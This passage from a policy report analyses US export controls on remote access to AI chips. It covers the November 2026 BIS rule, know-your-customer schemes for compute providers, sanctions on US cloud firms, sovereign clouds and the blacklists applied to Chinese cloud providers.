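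It will be difficult to check whether a training run qualifies for the exemption. Recommender systems need training too, and, as Heim and colleagues point out, a provider cannot see what data a customer trains on without looking into the customer's files. The provider could see that a large training run was under way, but would have to rely on the customer to say what kind of model it was for. The exemption therefore looks like the easiest part of the rule to abuse.

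### What a supplier has to find out

BIS has few inspectors abroad, so it has made the companies that sell chips and servers responsible for the checking. Suppose a server maker receives an order for 1,000 B200s from a Japanese data centre. It has to obtain the results of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to pass them to BIS. If the results show that Chinese customers already use 200 B200s there, those chips total 7.2 million TPP. If 200 of the new chips are also for Chinese customers, the total will rise to 14.4 million, and the whole order will need a licence.

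The Japanese company may refuse to name its customers, or may not know who owns them. BIS treats either as a red flag, and unless the supplier can resolve it before shipping, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A supplier that asks no questions is now worse off than one that asks and gets an awkward answer, because the one that asked can at least apply for a licence.

BIS can also skip the general test. Without first publishing a new rule, it can tell a company in writing that shipments to a particular data centre need a licence.

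These conditions depend on honest disclosure, because the supplier relies on information from the data centre, which in turn relies on what its customers choose to tell it. An operator that lies can be punished, but a supplier with plausible paperwork has done what BIS asked. Nervous suppliers may go further than the law requires and use their sales contracts to bar data centres from serving Chinese customers, since that is cheaper than examining every tenant. That would also cut off many customers far below the threshold.

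### Ninety days for existing tenants

Chinese firms had signed long contracts for capacity in Southeast Asia before the rule appeared. Data centres that were already supplying covered companies with a "significant" amount of computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. The rule does not define "significant", but most law firms assume it means 12 million TPP.

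Operators that carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to withhold future chips, and how well that works depends on whether the operator plans to expand. A company that plans to double in size every year needs to keep Nvidia as a supplier, but one with a single large Chinese tenant, a full building and no plans to expand can ignore BIS until its chips wear out.

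In the earlier model, the benefit of disobeying (B) is also smaller than the full value of a contract. Tencent's contract is worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, but while AI chips are scarce, its provider could rent the same machines to another customer. If it gave up Tencent, it would lose only the difference in price and have the trouble of breaking the contract. Japan is also unlikely to punish a Japanese company for obeying the US, so the home penalty (H) is close to zero. The threat should therefore work well against this kind of operator, though less well if chips were plentiful and the operator had no other customers.

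Lenders to such data centres also have reason to worry. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises anyone who owns, finances or supplies a foreign data centre to check immediately which customers have Chinese owners. If a bank lent against seven years of rent from one Chinese tenant, repayment of the loan now depends on a licence from BIS.

### The licence for five countries

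The rule also singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. Advanced chips going to or moving within these countries now need a licence whatever their use, even if they serve only local customers. When deciding whether to grant a licence, BIS will consider how well the country runs its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review.

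Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the country licence if the supplier reports each month on the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The exemption covers only this licence, so an American cloud provider that rents too many chips to Chinese customers still needs a separate licence under section 744.24.

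| Data centre | Country licence | Section 744.24 licence if Chinese customers exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | No | Yes |
| Any owner, in the United States | No | No |

This is a serious handicap for the rest of Southeast Asia's data-centre industry. A Malaysian company has to wait for a licence, while Microsoft files a report. BIS learns from the reports where chips are going and can refuse chips to companies that need a licence. Over time, this difference may move capacity from local owners to American ones, which would give Washington a second ground for legal power over it.

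BIS can add countries to the list. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond by restricting imports, requiring further licences or adding the foreigners involved to the Entity List. These threats target host countries, which have so far had little reason to ask who rents the machines.

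The country licence exists partly because closing the rental route makes smuggling more attractive. While a Chinese firm could legally rent Blackwell chips in Johor, it had little need to smuggle them. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to get around the limits by designing their own advanced chips and having a foreign factory produce them.

### Were the rentals already illegal?

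BIS maintains that many of these rentals were illegal even before this rule, based on the words "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule. According to this rule's preamble, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or if it alone used more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing power remotely. BIS says that companies in violation should report themselves.

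This older control still applies alongside section 744.24, and it has no minimum size. A rental can fall under one, both or neither. The table shows this for a single Chinese customer that rents H100s.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese customer | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | No | No |
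| 4,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 4,000 | 2,400 | 38.0 million | Yes | Yes |

Under BIS's interpretation, the first and last of these were unlawful even before November 2026 if the supplier knew about the arrangement when it shipped the chips without a licence. Whether the INF Tech and Tencent deals were also unlawful depends on how much of each data centre the companies rent. In May 2026, Tan treated both deals as legal.

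BIS's position is defensible. The 2009 opinion was about the service of providing computing power, whereas the 2023 rule was about shipping chips, and a supplier can ship a chip to Indonesia for the benefit of someone in Shanghai. If an operator built a data hall to order for one Chinese tenant and bought the chips to fill it, it seems fair to say that the chips were shipped "for" that tenant.

It is much less convincing as a claim about what companies should have understood at the time. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* states flatly that US export controls did not bar such access before the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account contestable, and National Law Review compares it to a conjuring trick. In particular, a supplier could not have found the 50 per cent figure in the words "for an entity".

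A supplier that reports itself admits to an offence it may not have committed, but it risks a harsher penalty if it keeps quiet and BIS's interpretation prevails. This uncertainty gives BIS some leverage over past deals even if it never brings a case.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS gets its power over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports everything in the new rule, because parts of the rule seem to regulate computing rental services provided by non-American companies. It adds that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. Congress has described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. A company that challenged the rule would cite both BIS's campaign and Congress's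 description.

Supporters reply that BIS has only attached a condition to the chip. The Vanguard USA quotes the rule's description of itself as "a logical extension of existing controls". A bill's failure to pass also does not prove that BIS lacked the power, since Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has.

A court could uphold some parts of the rule and strike down others. BIS has its strongest legal case when it refuses to license a new shipment because of who will use the chips, since there is an export and BIS is controlling its purpose. Its case is weaker when an operator gives installed chips to a new tenant, because nothing moves and BIS has to argue that a change of remote user is a transfer. The demand that existing services obtain a licence within 90 days is the weakest part, because it applies even when there is no shipment and no change of use.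 WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. If a court struck down the last two parts, BIS could still get much of what it wants by refusing new chips to operators that ignored it.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this. It would also go further than the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that the Act would cover some foreign use of chips inside the United States.

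The rule also has unusual origins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. Any disagreement need not affect the rule's legal force, but BIS has to decide on licences, interpret the undefined terms and pursue violations, and it may do so reluctantly.

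### Is the rule a good idea?

The main argument for the rule is consistency. A ban on selling chips to Chinese companies achieves little if the same companies can use them remotely, and the Institute for Security and Technology called cloud rental "a path of least resistance" for getting round the controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had used for years. The rule also restricts the largest users most. Tencent would struggle to find 46 unconnected data centres, while a Chinese company with a few dozen chips may notice no change.

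For some chips, consistency is an argument against the rule. The United States now allows the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, to be sold to buyers in China under licence. The licence terms of January 2026 cap a product's sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, which could still be a very large number of chips. If BIS approves a sale of H200s to a company in Shenzhen, it will struggle to explain why the same company is not allowed to rent 800 of them in Malaysia. The rule makes the most difference for Blackwell and later chips, which have at least 2.3 times the computing power of an H200 and which Chinese developers normally cannot buy.

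The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* also objected to the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that limits on remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States as well as abroad. This seems less of a problem for the November rule, which does not apply to data centres in the United States. The rule mostly burdens foreign operators and the American suppliers that lose sales to them. Tan's worry that heavy checks will drive those operators to Chinese chips applies fully here, but only once Chinese makers have chips to spare.

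No figures on licences or compliance were available at the beginning of December 2026, less than two weeks after the rule took effect, so there is no evidence yet on how it works in practice. The first test comes on 17 February 2027. If operators apply for licences in large numbers or give up their Chinese contracts, the threat of losing future chips will have worked. If most of them do neither, BIS will have to decide whether to cut off data centres in friendly countries, including some that buy many American chips.

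## Orders to US cloud firms about their customers abroad

Because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are American companies, the US government can order them directly to stop serving a customer, and the order applies in Frankfurt and São Paulo as well as in Virginia. With a Malaysian or Japanese data centre operator, BIS can instead threaten to cut off future chips.

The usual legal tool is economic sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president bar "US persons" from dealing with a named party or a whole country. US persons include American citizens and residents, companies organised under US law, and those companies' foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated in Ireland or Singapore usually falls outside the definition, but its American parent is barred from approving or assisting business that would be illegal for the parent. Since a cloud region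 depends on the parent's software, engineers and account systems, the subsidiary could hardly do such business without the parent's help.

Export controls are weaker here, because BIS has long held that renting out a computer is not an export. The Entity List, BIS's blacklist, bars American suppliers from shipping chips to a listed company but does not by itself close the company's cloud account, so iFlytek could keep renting computing power after it was listed. Treasury's blocking sanctions require US cloud firms to close the account, because they forbid US persons to provide any service to the sanctioned company.

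In the earlier model of compliance, an American firm that disobeys a US order could lose most of its business (L). Any penalty for obeying would have to come from the host country, and few host countries could penalize Amazon as heavily as Washington could.

The main limit of such an order is that it binds only American firms. INF Tech rents computing power in Indonesia, and Tencent rents it in Japan, from companies that are not American, so an order to AWS would not affect either. The US government may also reduce its own reach by restricting US companies' data centres abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the president has talked of doing so, though it is unclear what policy might follow. Any data centres that an American firm gave up would probably pass to an owner to which the US government cannot give such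 orders.

### From identifying a customer to suspending it

If an order names a customer that uses its real name, the provider only has to close an account. An order about a class of customers, such as all Chinese-owned developers of large models, is much harder to carry out because the provider must first find them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out an early and detailed five-step design for doing this, modelled on the checks that banks make against money laundering.

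1. **Identify the customer.** The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number and list of directors, and checks them against government registers. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud firms had no duty to verify who their customers were.

2. **Find the owner.** Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The second half of the definition matters. If one person holds a start-up through five shell companies with 20 per cent each, no single shell reaches 25 per cent, but that person still controls the start-up.

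3. **Measure the use.** Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total operations without looking at its code or data:

   operations = number of chips × seconds × operations per second per chip

Egan and Heim would start the checks at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. That amount is commonly estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take 58 days to do that many.

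4. **Report.** The provider tells the government about customers that match a high-risk profile. Warning signs include unclear funding, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and requests for more compute than today's leading models need.

5. **Suspend.** The provider refuses the job or closes the account.

The main advantage of renting computing power over selling chips is that a provider can shut off an account at any time. Once a chip has gone to China, the United States cannot get it back or control its use. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They wanted providers to watch the largest users, and licences to be required only for companies on the Entity List seeking compute above the threshold.

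The November 2026 rule sets its threshold by the speed of the chips in use, at about 758 H100s, while Egan and Heim set theirs by the total work done. On the same assumptions, 758 H100s would take more than two years to reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Egan and Heim's scheme would have affected only a handful of customers in 2023 and would miss most rentals that now need a licence.

Heim and colleagues developed the design further in 2024. They compare cloud providers to airlines, which governments already require to keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to some people. They would also extend the checks to American customers who train very large models. This extension would matter for an agreed limit on training runs, which would have to bind American developers too, but not for denying compute to China.

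Banks' experience suggests that customers could evade reporting rules and that providers could ignore them. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers soon learned to split their deposits. An AI developer could likewise split a training run into four accounts of 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations each. A provider with all four accounts might notice, but four providers with one account each would have to share information, and Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict that. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, because regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

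A customer's purpose is harder to check than its identity. A customer can claim to be running a finished model when it is training a new one, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants its chips networked, since training and routine use tend to need different arrangements. This seems workable for very large runs, but a customer that knows about the test can order the arrangement expected for routine use.

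### The customer-verification proposal of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make part of this compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) bases the proposal on President Trump's executive order of 19 January 2021 about malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the proposal also carried out parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

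The proposal covered American sellers of infrastructure as a service, the raw computing power, storage and networking that customers use as they like. These firms and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any dealing with a foreigner that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model that could help hackers. The proposal defined knowledge as broadly as export law does, so a provider could not have avoided its duty by ignoring signs of such training. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Commerce Secretary could also have prohibited or put conditions on service to customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. That power would have created a general legal route from identifying customers to suspending their service.

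The Commerce Department's proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's, which would have exempted customers working below the scale of GPT-4. A Kenyan shop with a small website on AWS would have had to prove its identity. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* calls the definition of covered products "expansive" because it included proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses. Providers would have needed audits and government approval for their identification programmes, and would have faced civil and criminal penalties for violations.

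Commerce took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and then seems to have dropped it. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the duty to report training runs. His own 2021 order remained, so Commerce could still have finalized the rule on identity checks. But a March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as not enacted. In May 2026, Tan called the cloud "a largely unregulated channel".

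For data centres abroad, the November 2026 rule replaces part of the proposal by requiring chip suppliers to obtain the results of customer checks. It does not create a general duty for American cloud firms to verify foreign customers.

### Renting chips inside the United States

When Google buys a chip for a data centre in Iowa, there is no export for BIS to license, and the November rule does not close this gap. National Law Review reads the rule this way because the regulations define a transfer as a change within a "foreign country" and the rule's note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center". WilmerHale points out that American firms' data centres abroad are not exempt, so heavy use by AWS's Chinese customers could trigger the licence requirement in Tokyo but not in Oregon.

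This gives Chinese developers a new reason to rent in the United States. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would push them to do so. Training does not have to happen near a model's users, so distance is only a minor obstacle. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States already, but he has little evidence of how much. So far, fear of American surveillance has probably deterred them more than any rule.

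Some restrictions do apply to these rentals. In a May 2025 policy statement, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS treated training models for Chinese-headquartered companies as a warning sign of possible use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning applied to data centres "wherever located", including those in the United States. But it covers only those uses, and a chatbot developer can plausibly deny intending them.

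The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would have gone further, because a Chinese customer would have needed a licence to take an advanced model trained in Iowa back to China. The November rule, which restricted rentals abroad, also abolished that control, as Morrison Foerster records, so BIS lost its clearest opportunity to intervene in domestic rentals.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap if the Senate passed it. Under rules based on the act, cloud firms would have to check that buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) predicts serious disruption, because the firms built their compliance systems on nearly twenty years of assurance that renting out computing power is not an export. Tan notes that the new power could be useful in negotiations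 with Beijing even if BIS never used it.

The Senate version also has a gap. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that it covers only infrastructure as a service. A company would need permission to train a model on bare machines it rents, but not on a managed platform, where the provider sets up and runs the machines. IAPS recommends a wider definition.

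BIS may need this law, but the president has other powers. The 2024 proposal relied on emergency powers that apply to services as well as goods. The Treasury could immediately sanction a named Chinese developer, which would force US cloud firms to close its accounts both in the United States and abroad. But sanctions would also cut the developer off from American banks and nearly all other American business, which makes them too drastic for a dispute over the size of a training run.

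### Chinese customers behind intermediaries

Even a clear order can fail if the customer buys through someone else. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies have sought restricted US technology through cloud services. Public tender documents from 2024 describe some of these cases. Shenzhen University used a Chinese company, Yunda Technology, to get an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS because Alibaba could not supply enough computing power for its model. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure, also through a local company.

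These documents are good evidence that intermediaries existed and that the buyers did not think they had to hide, but weak evidence of a military threat. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for each H100, $28,000 buys 7,000 chip-hours, or 36 days on one eight-chip server. A tender may also show only what a buyer wanted, and the known purchases were probably legal.

Such purchases fall far below both Egan and Heim's threshold and the November rule's. The 2024 proposal might have caught some of them, because it covered small accounts and foreign resellers. Sichuan University would be hard to catch even under that proposal, because it bought access to a finished model and never rented a machine.

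Larger customers have more to gain from hiding behind shell companies and virtual private networks. A cloud firm could refuse every foreign customer above a certain size, which would remove the need to tell a Chinese shell company from a genuine Singaporean business. Tan thinks the lost revenue and the anger of allies would outweigh the benefit. He would first apply strict checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audit customers who exceed a compute threshold.

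### How US firms cut off Russia

American cloud firms' largest withdrawal from a country was from Russia, and they began it before anyone ordered them to. In March 2022, within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped taking new cloud customers in Russia. Existing customers mostly kept their service. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business-management and design software to Russian companies, with a deadline in March 2024, and Microsoft told Russian business customers that it would suspend many of its cloud products.

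The American order came later, on 12 June 2024, when the Treasury used its sanctions powers to forbid US persons to provide certain services to anyone in Russia from 12 September. The ban covered IT consultancy and design, as well as support and cloud services for business-management and design software. BIS added a matching licence requirement for the software itself. The ban's terms did not cover renting computing power in general, so a Russian company that lost its accounting system under the order could still lawfully rent a server.

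Some firms cut off more service than the order required. Notion, an American maker of note-taking software, closed its Russian accounts on 9 September 2024, citing the new restrictions. For a firm with little Russian revenue, leaving was cheaper than working out which products it could still legally sell to which customers.

Russian customers had time to prepare, because they had three months' notice of the American ban and had seen the firms retreating for two years before that. Many could move to 1C, the dominant Russian maker of accounting and business software, or to Yandex and VK, which offer cloud hosting. Engineers who relied on specialised Western design tools had fewer good substitutes, and some companies kept using old or unlicensed copies.

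### Nayara Energy

Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy much faster. Nayara runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Microsoft suspended the services four days later, and Nayara's staff lost access to their Outlook email and Teams accounts.

Neither the United States nor India had ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off. Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe and evidently feared breaking European sanctions, although Nayara and its staff were in India. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had cut it off from data and services it had paid for. While the service was down, Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, and its refinery kept running. Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July.

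| | Russia, 2024 | Nayara Energy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | US Treasury order, after an earlier EU ban | EU sanctions; no US or Indian order |
| Time taken | Three months from order to deadline | Four days from listing to suspension |
| Effect on the customer | Loss of business and design software | Loss of email and Teams for about eight days |
| Substitute | 1C, Yandex, VK; weaker for design tools | Rediff for email |

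Both cases involved mainly office and business software. An AI developer can save copies of a half-trained model every few hours and resume the run elsewhere, so a suspension may destroy very little work. Finding a new provider would be harder, though. Nayara could replace its email within days because many companies sell email, but hardly any could supply 15,000 Blackwell chips at short notice. An order to suspend a training run is therefore most effective while advanced chips are scarce and other providers are under similar orders.

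Nayara's case also shows that foreign governments can influence an American cloud firm. Europe affected a service in India because Microsoft had more to lose in Europe than from one Indian customer. India could then push back through its own courts. But Microsoft was also talking to the European Union about continuing the service, and it is hard to know whether the courts or the talks mattered more.

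### Should American clouds keep their Chinese customers?

One reason to leave Chinese developers on American clouds is that Washington can use US surveillance law to learn about their activity there. Cloud firms generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability to do so. Even billing data would show when a Chinese developer started a large training run, how many chips it used and when it stopped.

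It is unclear how useful these orders are, and Tan urges Congress to examine the question before acting. Public evidence cannot settle it because any successes would be secret. Billing data does not show how good the resulting model is, and the developer may release the model anyway, which would let anyone test it.

The intelligence argument is also stronger for some rentals than for others. The US government can order Microsoft to hand over records about a Chinese developer that uses Azure, but it has no such provider to order when the developer uses a Japanese-owned data centre, so driving the developer out of that data centre would lose much less information. On intelligence grounds alone, the November rule is therefore better targeted than the Remote Access Security Act, because the rule doesn't restrict rentals inside the United States.

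The other reason is money. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said, without giving figures, that ByteDance was "a top customer at Oracle, Google, and several other clouds". Nvidia also says that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. Supporters of controls reply that cheap access to the best chips helps Chinese companies catch up with American AI developers and take their customers. The two sides are partly counting different companies' profits, since a rental that earns money for Oracle may reduce OpenAI's profits.

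The revenue argument looks weak for now. Chips are scarce, so Oracle, like Tencent's Japanese provider, could probably find another tenant. Egan and Heim's case for continuing to monitor the customers applies in any market, but only if the government is willing to suspend an account once it sees something alarming. If the government waits until a training run is finished, the customer already has the model and no longer needs the chips.

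### Sovereign clouds

American orders have also worried customers outside China. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the episode alarmed European governments, many of which run their offices on Microsoft software. Later that year the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

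A sovereign cloud is meant to be one that no foreign government can read or switch off. American firms have tried to offer this protection themselves. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. In January 2026 AWS opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, under separate German companies and with staff who live in the European Union. AWS says this cloud can keep running even if it loses its connection to the rest of the world.

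These measures would slow an American order but probably wouldn't stop it. Amazon owns the German companies, and the US government could forbid it to supply them with software updates and replacement parts. The cloud might run for months without these while becoming steadily less secure. Microsoft's promise to sue helps only if Microsoft wins. In June 2025 one of its French executives told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never get French data without French consent.

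France has a stricter requirement for some sensitive government data. The provider must hold a SecNumCloud certificate, which limits the share that non-European companies may own. Thales, a French defence company, set up a provider called S3NS that runs Google's technology under French control, much as local companies run AWS and Azure in mainland China. The US government can't order S3NS directly, as it can Google, but it could order Google to stop supporting the software.

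Purely European providers such as OVHcloud avoid that risk too, but European firms had only about 15 per cent of their home market in 2025. A ministry could feasibly move its files to one of them, but training a leading AI model there is much harder because few have enough chips. The chips they do have mostly come from Nvidia, so a European government that replaces AWS with OVHcloud still depends on American chips, and BIS can attach conditions to the next delivery.

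More cut-offs, including any ordered to limit compute, would probably speed this shift. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through American providers may make it harder for those providers to sell abroad, especially to governments. European customers have little reason to think they will be next if the US government orders the accounts of a few Chinese developers closed under a published rule, but much more reason to worry if it uses the same power against a court official or in a trade dispute with an ally. A shift to European-owned providers need not weaken an agreed limit on training runs, because European governments could order those providers to carry out the same five steps.

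## Blacklisting a Chinese cloud firm's foreign units

The US government can order Microsoft to close an account, but it has no such power over Alibaba or Huawei. It can instead forbid other companies to supply them, invest in them or deal with them. Several agencies keep blacklists for this purpose. Depending on the list, a blacklisted cloud provider might be barely affected or could be shut out of most of the world's banks. On 23 November 2026 BIS blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, possibly the first part of the group it had ever blacklisted.

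### Four blacklists

The mildest blacklist is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the section 1260H list after a clause in a defence act. A listed company can keep its suppliers, bank accounts and private customers. It cannot win Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the Pentagon may not buy its products through third parties either, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The listing therefore does no direct harm to a cloud region in Jakarta that has never served the US military. Investors do react to the list, however. Tencent's shares fell when the Pentagon listed it in January 2025, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as ‘no basis’ amid media reports* (2025).

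The Treasury keeps a separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose publicly traded shares and bonds Americans may not buy. Being listed makes it harder for a company to raise money but does not affect its suppliers. Huawei is on the list, but the ban has little effect on it because its shares do not trade on any exchange. A ban would hurt Alibaba much more because its shares trade in New York. Its market value was about $217 billion in early December 2026, according to *Alibaba Aktie* (2026). US officials considered banning investment in Alibaba in January 2021 and decided against it.

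The Entity List makes it harder for a provider to run its data centres. Anyone, American or foreign, who supplies a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export law needs a licence, and BIS often reviews applications with a presumption of refusal. For a cloud provider, the rule covers servers, network switches, spare parts and much commercial software. It does not cover published open-source software, so a listed provider can still build its service on Linux. Listing also does not stop customers from buying from the provider or banks from handling its money.

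Blocking sanctions are the harshest measure. They forbid US persons to deal with a company and freeze any of its property that is in the United States or held by US persons. Under some sanctions programmes, the Treasury can also threaten foreign banks that serve the company with the loss of their accounts at American banks, which they need to make payments in dollars. In December 2023 the United States extended this threat to banks that financed Russia's war industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia. A Chinese cloud provider under such sanctions could struggle to pay its landlord in Singapore, because the landlord's bank might refuse the rent. The Treasury has not imposed blocking sanctions on Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei.

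| List | Agency | What a cloud provider loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H | Pentagon | US military contracts | Suppliers, investors, private customers |
| Investment ban | Treasury | American buyers of its shares and bonds | Suppliers and customers |
| Entity List | BIS | Chips, servers, parts and software under US export law | Customers, banks, most investors |
| Blocking sanctions | Treasury | All dealings with US persons, and many foreign banks | Business that needs neither dollars nor American suppliers |

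### Closing the American market

The Commerce Department can also forbid the use of a foreign provider's services in the United States. Its rule in the Federal Register (2024) lets it review technology and services from any supplier that a "foreign adversary" such as China owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and prohibit transactions that pose an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky.

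A similar ban on Alibaba Cloud would close its American regions to US customers and might stop American companies from using its regions in Asia. It would not affect a Thai company that uses Alibaba's Bangkok region. The ban would therefore reduce Alibaba's foreign revenue without limiting the computing power it uses abroad.

Alibaba could also challenge a ban in court. The department relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects "informational materials" and personal communications from such orders. Lawfare's *TikTok Wins Round One* describes how a judge used these exceptions in September 2020 to stop the government from removing TikTok from American app stores. A cloud provider that hosts websites and messages could make the same argument, though the argument would be weaker for a customer who only rents chips to train a model.

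The US government has twice considered restricting Alibaba's cloud business. The Commerce Department was reviewing it in 2022, partly because it worried that Beijing could obtain American customers' data, but announced no restrictions. The Trump administration later proposed restrictions and then dropped them, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. Trade diplomacy is a plausible reason. Reuters found in June 2026 that the administration was also holding back more than 100 proposed additions to the Entity List to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The proposed additions included the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT.

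### Who decides, and how a company gets off

The Deputy Secretary of Defense decided which companies to include in the June 2026 edition of the Pentagon's list. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), a listed company must provide commercial services or make or export goods, and it must operate "directly or indirectly in the United States". A cloud provider with no American business would fall outside the list. The law also requires a link to the Chinese military or to Beijing's programme for sharing civilian technology with it. The Pentagon must publish the list every year until the end of 2030 and consider additions and removals at least once a year.

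Companies have sometimes successfully challenged military listings in court. In 2021 a judge suspended an investment ban on the phone maker Xiaomi because the Pentagon had too little evidence of military links. Mobile World Live's *Xiaomi investment ban put on hold* quotes the judge's finding that Xiaomi "produces commercial products for civilian use". The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from its list two months later.

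The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, when appropriate, the Treasury, according to the Federal Register. To add a company, the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that give it reason to believe the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can block a removal.

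A listed company can ask in writing to be removed. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed one Chinese company after concluding from additional information that it posed no significant risk. If the committee refuses, courts offer little help, because Congress exempted export controls from the law that companies normally use to challenge unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued over its listing, but in 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend it. The company had to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, which is much harder than showing that BIS had weak evidence.

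In practice, diplomacy can matter more than the committee's criteria. BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and the Apex case. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that a static list loses value because buyers keep finding new intermediaries. But the list still matters for enforcement. According to CSIS, six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026, up to the time of its analysis, came from Entity List violations.

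### Alibaba's suit against the Pentagon

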